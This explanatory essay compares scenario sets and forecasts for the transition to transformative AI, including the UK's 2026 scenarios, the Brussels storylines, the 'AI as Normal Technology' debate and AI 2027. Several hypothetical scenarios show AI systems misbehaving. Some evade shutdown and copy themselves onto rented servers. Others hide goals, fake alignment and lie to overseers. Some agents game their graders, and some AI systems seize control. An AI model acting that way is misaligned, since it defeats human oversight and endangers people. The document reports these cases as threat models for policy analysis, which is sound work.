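# Soft and hard landings after transformative AI, and how knowledge might survive a collapse

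## What soft and hard landings mean, and how AI scenarios are built

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Governments and researchers disagree about when and how abruptly it will come. In a soft landing, the transition is slow or orderly enough for governments, courts, schools and power companies to adapt and keep working. In a hard landing, it outpaces them and some of them fail. The worst hard landings could end in a collapse of industrial society that many people survive. The survivors would have to rebuild from whatever knowledge remained, and they or their descendants might build advanced AI again.

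Economists use "soft landing" to mean a slowdown that brings inflation under control without a recession. In AI research the phrase has no settled meaning, and it conflates three questions that need separate answers: how fast AI systems improve, how fast the economy and society change in response, and whether institutions survive the change.

### Progress, social change and the survival of institutions

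Researchers have an established term, takeoff, for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff ends with superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. It may be slow or fast. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes an extreme case called a "discontinuous take-off", in which a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. Even a fast takeoff need not mean a hard landing, since the new systems might stay inside laboratories for years, or well-prepared institutions might cope. A slow takeoff gives institutions more time to prepare, but they may not use it.

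*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models and checked by staff, separates three stages that forecasters often confuse. A capability exists once the first system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include the capability. Transformation begins when productivity, employment, national security or geopolitics measurably shift. The gaps between these stages can be long. American manufacturing as a whole became more productive only two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so electricity is a weak guide to how long the gaps will be for AI. Sufficiently capable AI might also help with its own deployment.

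Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for full automation of labour only by 2116. Some of that 69-year gap is an expected delay between machines being able to do a job and being used to do it. Some of it probably comes from the wording, because small changes to a survey question change the answers a good deal.

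Knowing the date of takeoff or deployment doesn't answer the third question, because a society can keep its courts and utilities intact through very rapid change, and can lose some of them by mishandling a modest technology.

### Breakdown, collapse and extinction

Institutional breakdown is the failure of organizations such as governments, utilities, universities and archives to do their work. It can be local and brief, as when a city government loses its computers to ransomware for a month while the rest of the country continues to function.

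A collapse is much larger than a breakdown. It is a lasting loss of the organisation, industry and technology that support a society, but some people survive. Many breakdowns at once might cause a collapse if each failing institution deprived others of power, money or skilled staff, though most breakdowns end in repair. In an extinction, nobody survives to rebuild.

The philosopher William MacAskill uses a narrower term, catastrophic setback, for a catastrophe that sets technology back at least 100 years. He calls one danger of such a setback Sisyphus risk. If building advanced technology involves a dangerous period, a society that falls back has to go through that period again and face the existential risk (the risk of extinction or permanent ruin) a second time.

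### From forecasts to scenarios

A forecast gives a date or a probability for an event, and later events can prove it wrong. A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans. It has to be plausible and internally consistent, but it doesn't have to be likely. Some scenarios stand alone, such as AI 2027, a storyline from the AI Futures Project. Planners more often write several, so they can test a plan against more than one future.

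The economist Anton Korinek (2023) described three scenarios in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform all human work tasks (Sarma and colleagues require only most economically valuable work). In the first scenario, business as usual, AI automates some cognitive tasks and the displaced workers move into new jobs that are on average more productive. In the second, AI advances gradually to AGI over 20 years. The third is the same as the second, except that AGI arrives within five years. The first scenario assumes that there is no upper limit to the complexity of the tasks the human brain can handle, so workers can keep moving to harder ones. The other two assume that there is a limit and that machines will eventually reach it.

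Korinek and Suh built an economic model of how each scenario would affect output and wages. Wages rise at first in all three scenarios, while labour is still scarce. In the two AGI scenarios, output then grows much faster and wages collapse, because abundant machines replace scarce workers. The model assumes an efficient economy in which competition sets pay. In practice, regulation, slow-moving organisations and chip shortages could all delay these changes, and a society might decide to keep human judges and priests regardless of what machines can do.

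The second and third scenarios differ only in speed. The slower one allows 15 more years to reform taxes and benefits, but wages fall in both. Korinek judged each of the three scenarios to have a probability above 10 per cent. These minimums add up to only 30 per cent, which leaves the other 70 per cent unallocated.

One economist can choose three scenarios by judgement, but larger sets call for a procedure. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that the office first built in 2023 with more than 70 experts. In 2023, the planners began by choosing five critical uncertainties, which are factors that matter greatly for the future of AI and whose outcomes are unknown. For each one, they defined two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 2⁵, or 32, combinations. They compared every outcome with every other and discarded the combinations that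 made no sense, a technique called morphological analysis. This left 13 combinations. The experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a narrative for each.

The Centre for Future Generations used a similar method with more factors. It listed 25, kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI has sped up AI research at least threefold or whether one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else. Nine yes-or-no questions allow 512 combinations, so the team eliminated pairs and triplets of answers that did not fit together. For instance, it ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would make AI a national security priority only if progress was that rapid. About ten storylines remained, and the team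 settled on five scenarios after comments from 20 outside experts.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without its maker. The team left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it thought those futures were unlikely. It is therefore a mistake to treat the number of bad endings in a set like this as a probability.

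The last step is to use the scenarios, and the British office recommends three exercises for this. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress-testing, they test an existing policy against every scenario and note where it fails. The third exercise adds a shock, such as the failure of a safety check everyone had relied on.

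### The British scenarios of June 2026

The current British scenarios use six uncertainties: AI capability, access to AI, security, adoption, the displacement of workers, and cooperation between countries. "Security" covers both whether AI systems act as intended and how much harm malicious users do with them. The Government Office for Science scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5 relative to what is plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026.

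| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3* | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

*The narrative gives 3; an annex to the same document gives 2.

In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power, good data and better designs. AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people remain better at open-ended work, negotiation and judgement. Firms adopt AI about as fast as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century. A market correction in 2028 slows growth without causing a recession in Britain, and most job losses are among junior staff in fields such as software, customer service and accountancy. Cyber defences generally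 keep up with attacks, but fabricated media damage trust in elections, and populist parties campaign against AI. Government has more time to prepare than in any other scenario, though the office warns that a sudden breakthrough after a lull could catch institutions off guard.

Open Frontier has the same level of capability. Geopolitical conflict has disrupted the supply of chips, and open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. AI is adopted as fast as the early internet was. Technology, finance and professional services firms lay off junior staff and some middle managers, most of whom find other work, often at much lower pay. Security is far worse than in Slow Burn. AI can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks, attackers generally outpace defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown. Chinese models have become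 the default outside the United States and Europe, and Western regulators have little control over them.

Augmented Growth is the hopeful scenario. By 2030, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced human a month. But law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most decisions. Unemployment stays stable, real wages grow at a pace last seen in the 2000s, and the economy could grow by up to a third over the 2030s. Public services improve. Earlier accidents have pushed developers and allied governments to adopt shared safety standards, but nobody can be sure that every country complies.

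Transformation Economy assumes the same AI capability but goes badly for workers. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market. Firms use AI mainly to replace staff, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and the resulting drop in consumer spending cancels almost all of the expected growth. Income tax receipts fall while welfare spending rises. The AI systems mostly do what their operators intend, but everyone now has cheap expert help, including legal drafting, and the resulting volume of activity overwhelms institutions.

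In Take-Off, automated AI research sets off rapid self-improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task. A partnership between the American government and its leading companies controls them, with China close behind. The leading system developed hidden goals during training and now runs critical infrastructure. Amid the race, its owners dismiss the warnings. Managers approve recommendations they struggle to understand. Unemployment rises above recession levels, while economic growth matches the post-war boom. The office writes that, at the extreme, this could pose an existential threat.

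In both of the last two scenarios, half of the displaced workers find new jobs, but growth stalls in Transformation Economy and booms in Take-Off because the two make different assumptions about spending. In Transformation Economy, profits leave Britain and the unemployed buy less, while in Take-Off, asset owners spend and invest enough to make up for the lost demand. A finance ministry working out whether it could afford a response would need to examine that assumption closely, and the capability score would not help much.

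The office also left any action by the British government out of the set, because officials are meant to test policies against it. The scenarios therefore describe the pressure on institutions but not their response. Whether Transformation Economy is a hard landing for Britain depends on what Parliament, the tax authorities and the welfare system do about it.

The office revised an earlier set of scenarios that it had published in April 2025. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn, because the office no longer thought AI likely to disappoint conclusively. "AI Wild West" became Open Frontier, and its capability score fell from 3 to 1, so it now represents a slowdown. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" became Transformation Economy, and its adoption score rose from 3 to 5, because mass job displacement requires a great many firms to use AI. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "AI on a Knife Edge" merged into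 Take-Off, whose safety score fell from 4 to 1. The merger left room for a new scenario, Augmented Growth, which the office added partly to balance risks with opportunities. The office also separated job displacement from adoption so that it could score a future in which everyone uses AI and few people lose their jobs.

### Five storylines with ten endings

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios, which differ mainly in how fast AI progresses and how few actors control it. Each scenario splits late into two endings. This helps distinguish takeoff from landing, because the technology follows much the same course up to the split, but institutions fare very differently in the two endings.

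The slowest storyline, The Plateau, shows this. High-quality data runs short, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investment dries up. In one ending, a last giant training run disappoints, share prices fall, and most people have time to adapt to useful but limited tools. In the other, the run succeeds, but a rival soon releases an open-weight model of similar strength, and in December 2027 a research collective removes that model's safeguards. Ransomware then cripples retailers, logistics networks and municipal governments.

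Big AI assumes that AI agents are capable but still need human supervision, and that three American companies hold roughly 85 per cent of the market. In one ending, AI does an estimated 40 per cent of cognitive work in the American economy by 2029, while unemployment rises and protests grow. In the other, the companies threaten to withdraw their services from Europe, and the European Union weakens its planned data rules. Elections go on as before and institutions still appear to work, but governments can no longer pass laws that the companies strongly oppose. Counting closed ministries would not detect this kind of institutional failure.

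Governments do more in the Diplomacy scenario. An AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly through phishing and theft from digital wallets, before its developer shuts it down. The scare prompts countries to cooperate. In the better ending, they sign a treaty with licences, inspections and a 25 per cent tax on licensed companies. In the worse one, the United States and China agree not to release stronger models, but the agreement starts to break down because of their rivalry. In Arms Race, there is no such scare, and neither side can reliably check what the other is building. The scenario leads either to a war over Taiwan, in which automated command systems retaliate within seconds, or to a nuclear standoff that leaves three wary blocs.

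In Take-off, the fastest storyline, AI takes over its own development. One ending is a world of abundance that AI largely manages and people barely understand. In the other, the AI systems have only pretended to share human aims, and they seize control in 2032.

The two sets agree on much, including that automated AI research would turn steady progress into a takeoff. They differ on the role of governments. Treaties and pauses feature heavily in the Brussels set, while the British set leaves the UK government's actions for the reader to decide. The Brussels set is also almost a year older. In The Plateau, Özcan and colleagues had progress levelling off by late 2026, with agents that still lose their way in long tasks. The Government Office for Science, using data from the evaluator METR, reports that the length of software tasks AI completes about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes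 of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. These figures cover only software and end before late 2026, so they cast some doubt on the storyline's assumption about agents but cannot show whether progress levelled off.

Neither set of scenarios includes a collapse with survivors. The Taiwan war scenario ends after strikes on data centres, with a nuclear threat unresolved. In the scenario where AI systems seize control, 220 million people live in comfortable enclaves by 2196, while machines keep industry running and spread to other stars. All the technology still works, although humanity has lost its power.

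### Planning without probabilities

Planners who write sets of AI scenarios want policy that works whether the transition is fast or slow. Korinek recommends preparing for each scenario, watching the indicators, and adjusting policy as evidence comes in. A government might introduce a small basic income now, for example, and raise it only if wages start to fall. Sarma and colleagues ask for plans with triggers for revision. Plans that assume a slow transition need revising if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. Safety rules should respond to what AI can do, since a dangerous capability can cause harm before it becomes widespread, while employment policy can wait for effects in the labour market.

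Both scenario teams deliberately left out probabilities. The Centre for Future Generations considered including them but decided they would distract policymakers from the decisions that lead to each future. Sarma and colleagues defend a similar stance by comparing it to military planning, where defence staffs prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is.

Setting priorities among scenarios requires some estimate of their probabilities, because money spent on one future is not available for another, but a rough estimate can be enough. A measure that costs C and prevents a loss of L in only one scenario pays for itself on average if the probability of that scenario is greater than C/L. For example, a measure that costs £1 billion and prevents £50 billion of damage needs a probability above 2 per cent. Officials do not have to agree whether the probability is 5 per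 cent or 40 to justify the measure, and even a rough lower bound like Korinek's can settle the matter. Cheap measures that help in every scenario can be justified without probabilities.

The objection applies when a measure helps in one future and does harm in another. For example, restrictions on open-weight models would reduce misuse in Open Frontier, but in Transformation Economy they would strengthen the two companies that already dominate the market. Flexibility does not remove that conflict, and a government that has to choose needs some view of which future is more likely. Sarma and colleagues propose conditional forecasts, which estimate how different policies would change the odds. These would help, though forecasters have no track record yet on questions of this kind.

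People who use a set of scenarios without probabilities tend to judge for themselves which are likely. When the British health department adapted the scenarios, it assumed high AI capability and used only three of the five: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This in effect ranked the two slower futures as the least likely. The department may well be right, but the published case study gives no probability for that choice.

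## The case that society will have time to adapt

The best-known case for a slow transition is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive. They count AI as a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, because they see it as a tool people can keep under control and expect it to spread through society much as earlier powerful technologies did. They present this as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

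### Four stages between a model and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to a changed economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. During adoption, people decide to use a product and learn to use it well. Adaptation follows as organisations, laws and customs change to make full use of it.

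Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference list the speed limits at each stage. At the invention stage, researchers tend to crowd into the same few approaches. At the product stage, the problem is reliability, because a model that usually gets a task right may be useless in a product that has to get it right every time. Test scores hide this problem, since AI can pass the bar exam and still be unreliable at the work lawyers do every day.

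Adoption depends on how fast people change their habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made those hours about 25 per cent more productive. Even if AI had doubled output in those hours, the total gain would have been at most 3.5 per cent.

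Adaptation is the least predictable stage, because it often requires many people to act together. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, as the pair note in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), even though the consequences of failing to modernise it are now obvious. Better models do little to speed up such reforms, so the pair expect the last two stages to determine how fast change happens. Where mistakes are dangerous, regulators deliberately slow the process further, as the American Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices. Regulators can also add limits later. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, they introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading.

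Slow adoption also holds back invention. Narayanan argues that AI has finished learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

Narayanan's slides also include the example of radiology. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, and the reason is apparently not any known skill at which radiologists still beat AI. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a set of tasks.

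### Electricity in American factories

The usual historical support for this argument is the electrification of industry. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the next year. David (1990) found that in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power driving factory machines. The share was just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

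A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long steel shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The first owners to electrify kept the shafts and belts and replaced the engine with a motor. Later owners installed a motor for each group of machines, and eventually one for each machine. Having a motor on each machine finally let them arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one department without stopping the rest.

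David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked well enough. Replacing them was not profitable until large utilities made power cheap and investment boomed in the 1920s. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades. It grew by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. The labour market also contributed. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70 per cent within a decade, and employers became choosier about whom they hired.

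Computers followed a similar course. DeLong's *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* recounts how the economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and how productivity surged only in the late 1990s.

Both histories support a long delay, but they also show that the delay can end quickly. A forecast for the 1920s based on the years before 1919 would have underestimated productivity growth by a factor of more than five. The comparison with AI is also disputed. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this would not make AI like earlier technologies.

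### The position in November 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation. They hold this view even though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to be widely available, including to people who want to misuse them. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. They said little about it in 2025, but measuring progress towards it is now the first item on their research agenda.

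They do not assume that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but they see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. In their CRUX project, which gives AI agents long, messy tasks, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers the agents wrote. This result is early and could soon be out of date at the current rate of progress, so the team plans to repeat the test with better models.

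Kapoor and colleagues have not changed their view on the pace of AI's effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Suppose that finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. AI that made discovery instant would cut the total only from twelve years to eight, and any further reduction would have to come from testing. Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently, and they criticise people who defend existing rules and professions for their own sake. This creates a tension in their position, because the delays they would like to shorten are often the ones that give society time to adapt.

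They have also come to expect that institutions will need to change more. In 2025 they argued that keeping control of AI would not need drastic policy interventions. They now write that adapting to it "will require dramatic institutional change". The statements are compatible, since one is about controlling AI and the other about adapting to it, but the later one means that a soft landing depends on reforms that may not happen. Their expected timescale has not changed. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with the magazine Persuasion, Narayanan still spoke of decades rather than months or years.

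### Software for a billion existing users

Factory owners had to buy motors and install them, whereas an AI company can give a new model to a billion existing users almost at once. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in two months, which seems to illustrate the same difference. Sarma and colleagues cited this growth as a reason to doubt the comparison with electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that releasing a technology is not the same as people adopting it. The popular chart of ChatGPT's growth compares it with social networks, which are of little use until other people join, and with Spotify, which at first required an invitation. The two months ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users were also too short for people to change how they work, and it apparently needed another year to reach 200 million. People also don't always use the tools they have. Almost a year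 after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose them on a given day.

The release of GPT-5 in 2025 weakens the reply, though. OpenAI included a switch that picks the model automatically, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically. Much of a year-long delay disappeared because the supplier changed a default setting, without users learning anything new. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. Their case holds up better for adaptation, since changing a default setting doesn't change a firm's contracts or legal duties.

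### AI that does the reorganising

Electrification had to wait for managers and engineers to redesign the factory, but AI agents might redesign an office themselves or do the work of its staff. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within 2 to 10 years and produce models so capable that today's estimates of what AI cannot do will be irrelevant.

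Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI are external to it. An AI system that improves its own design still cannot approve a medicine or pass a law. They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not bottlenecks, or sets off an arms race, as when both sides in a lawsuit use it to produce more documents. But they acknowledge in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement.

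The case is stronger for some delays than for others. Legislatures and drug regulators have procedures that AI cannot shorten without their consent. A private firm's habits are much weaker protection against rapid change, because a competitor can start afresh with AI in most roles. Factory owners in 1900 were slow to adopt electric power because their old plants were still profitable, but a translation agency has little equipment to protect and could lose its customers within months. On this reasoning, the delay should be longest in medicine, aviation and government, and shortest in lightly regulated office work.

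How much time society has to adapt also depends on who really makes the decisions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Narayanan himself seems to foresee chief executives leaving most big decisions to AI. If managers only sign what AI proposes, an organisation no longer has to move at human speed. Some researchers fear that people would gradually lose power this way even without a sudden takeoff.

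### Fast misuse and the case for resilience

Slow average adoption gives little protection against a few people who want to do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan grant this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), noting that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their optimism about misuse therefore rests on the balance between offence and defence. A capability that finds flaws in software helps criminals break in, but it also helps engineers fix the flaws first. The essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their argument about jobs but thinks the risks are serious enough that governments should keep some models off the market.

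Events in 2026 gave Thompson's side some support. Dean Ball's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* describes how Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at hacking that it changed the debate in Washington before the public could use it. In September Anthropic published 38 cases of misuse that it had stopped, five of them attempts to develop harmful biological agents. Gopal's *Taming ‘unsupervised children’* reports that in one of these, a filter blocked work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily, and the user took the same requests to a competitor. Gopal also reports a more relaxed view from Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Martin thinks that long-established security principles can contain rogue AI agents if they are applied rigorously, although many organisations do not do this.

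One response is non-proliferation, which means preventing most people from getting access to dangerous models. In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call this brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Once one developer releases a comparable open-weight model, the restriction fails everywhere. Narayanan adds in his slides that shocks then come more suddenly. He and Kapoor prefer resilience, which RAND's *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026) defines as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

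Another advantage of resilience is that officials do not have to predict each harm. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but as of September 2025 this had not happened, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Few foresaw how many people would use AI companions, or that chatbots would reinforce some users' delusions.

In November 2026 Kapoor and two colleagues called resilience the most neglected defence. AI safety researchers have concentrated on alignment, or making models pursue the aims that people intend, but users can undo the alignment of an open model. Kapoor's team would also monitor and contain AI systems, protect likely targets such as power grids and hospitals, and limit the damage when those defences fail. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly finds ambitious plans for building and aligning AI but little discussion of how to prepare society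 for it. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists practical measures, including protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, medical countermeasures, and cyber defence for organisations that cannot afford their own.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that misuse could kill very large numbers of people but still thinks that strict non-proliferation would both fail and damage freedom. The main weakness of the alternative, resilience, is that it requires far more people to act. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this and blame slow-moving government for some of the underinvestment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* supports resilience but warns that it "should not excuse preventable upstream risks", and would delay broad access to capabilities that favour attackers. The two policies complement each other more than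 the dispute suggests. Hospitals cannot replace vulnerable computers within a few weeks of a new hacking tool appearing, so a delayed release would give them time, but it would achieve little if they did not use that time to replace the computers.

### Observations that would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns AI's effects and not its capabilities. They describe its core as a very weak claim. This makes it hard to refute with news from the laboratories, so a fair test has to look at the effects that follow. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes five tests for telling an ordinary technological revolution from a break with the past.

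| Test | Sign of continuity | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple scaling models still predict AI performance | Predictions fail abruptly in many fields |
| Self-improvement | People still oversee how AI systems improve | Systems materially improve their own training, evaluation or deployment without oversight |
| Governance | Audits, safety testing and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
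| Resources | Computing power, energy and data remain scarce | Synthetic data and abundant computing remove the limits |
| Absorption | Labour markets, schools and law adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

The forecastability and resource tests measure the technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong on both and still expect slow effects. But they have said that self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. The governance and absorption tests bear most directly on whether society has time to adapt, but they are also the vaguest. Makrehchi sets no thresholds, and it isn't clear how to score a labour market that suffers for 18 months and then recovers.

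The argument would also be in doubt if working hours spent with AI rose as fast as the number of users, if established firms reorganised within a year of a major new model, or if hospitals and courts let AI make high-stakes decisions without the usual approvals. If CRUX agents wrote papers that satisfied expert reviewers, that would undermine the claim about open-ended work. Narayanan and Kapoor have also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. A clear win for AI at either would count against their view that people are already close to the limits of such tasks, but it would be little evidence of how fast organisations change.

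Economic statistics are the best measure of adaptation, but they come out late, and a government that waited for them could lose much of the time it expected to have to adapt. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor were planning to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a benchmark for AI agents, into an early warning system. It would show when agents reach the level of ability needed to transform a field, though Narayanan and Kapoor think ability alone is not always enough.

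## The case that change will come abruptly unless it is deliberately slowed

Narayanan and Kapoor treat self-improvement as a possible exception, but forecasters who expect an abrupt transition think it is only a few years away. They regard AI research as the most important job to automate, since a company that automates it gets better AI, which then does the research faster. Laws and organisations would change no faster than before, but they would have to deal with new AI systems every few months.

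### How AI could speed up its own development

At first, AI speeds up AI research only a little, because a model writes code and analyses results while people do everything else. The next model takes over more of the work. Once AI can do all of it, the size of the research staff depends on how many copies of the model the company's chips can run, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more copies. In the extreme case, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, each round of improvement arrives sooner than the last.

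Whether the rounds get shorter depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research effort. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and r is 2, the next two take about four and three months, and progress keeps accelerating until it hits some other limit. If r is 0.5, the next two take one year and two years, and progress keeps slowing. Nobody has measured r for fully automated research, which does not yet exist.

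This simple model leaves out experiments. To learn whether an idea works, researchers usually have to train a model, and extra researchers don't help much if they are all waiting for the same chips. If experiments take up half the time a project needs, AI that finished everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. Better researchers might learn more from smaller experiments, but it is unclear how much that would help. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson considers a future in which a shortage of computing power prevents a software-driven explosion. The AI Futures Project expects an explosion but also treats computing power as a major limit. Davidson cites its estimate that ten times as much computing power would make an explosion about five times faster.

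Data could be another limit. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project, discussed this in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thinks the strongest remaining reason to expect a plateau is that AI needs far more examples than a person to learn a new task. But he expects this to matter less in AI research, where a company can record thousands of employees at work, run hundreds of thousands of agents, and check whether the models they produce perform better. His argument is stronger for research that can be scored quickly and clearly than for open-ended work like the papers that the CRUX reviewers rejected.

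Kokotajlo bases his short timelines partly on METR's finding that AI can complete ever longer software tasks, and partly on revenue. He thinks AI able to automate the whole economy could eventually earn about $40 trillion a year, but would already exist when its makers were earning much less, perhaps $1 trillion to $4 trillion. If OpenAI's revenue keeps tripling every year, it will reach that scale in the early 2030s. The revenue argument is weaker, since a company could earn a trillion dollars from tools that people supervise.

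### The story told in AI 2027

AI 2027, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's system | Speed of algorithmic progress compared with unaided humans |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
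| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

In the scenario AI 2027, AI agents take over much of the routine coding during 2026, and China, which is short of chips, gathers its best researchers and computers into one national project. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2 from the AI company OpenBrain. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, a better programmer than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September it is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Research speeds up only 50-fold because OpenBrain lacks the computing power to run enough experiments. The scenario therefore still results in a fast takeoff after accounting for the main objection to one, that limited computing power would slow research.

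OpenBrain's safety researchers then find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them and plans to make its successor loyal to Agent-4. A whistleblower tells the press. In October 2027 a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

In one ending, the committee fears losing its lead over China and carries on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own aims, and Agent-5 wins the government's trust. The American and Chinese systems negotiate a sham peace, build a robot economy, and in 2030 kill humanity with biological weapons. Take-Off in the British set resembles the earlier part of this ending in its hidden goals and dismissed warnings.

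In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and researchers catch it lying and shut it down. The government pools the computing power of the leading American companies to stay ahead of China, and OpenBrain builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. These systems become superintelligent in 2028 and follow instructions. Humanity survives and grows rich, but a handful of people control the systems that run everything.

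### How the forecast has fared

The dates in AI 2027 were never quite its authors' best guess. When it came out, Kokotajlo's own median for AI at the level of human experts was 2028, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo said "around 2030". By July 2026 Kokotajlo thought it as likely as not that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. These milestones differ slightly, but the estimate clearly moved about two years later and then most of the way back within 15 months, which is a good reason to distrust any single year. Even 2030 is far earlier than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect, although their forecast is for AI's effects rather than for a capability.

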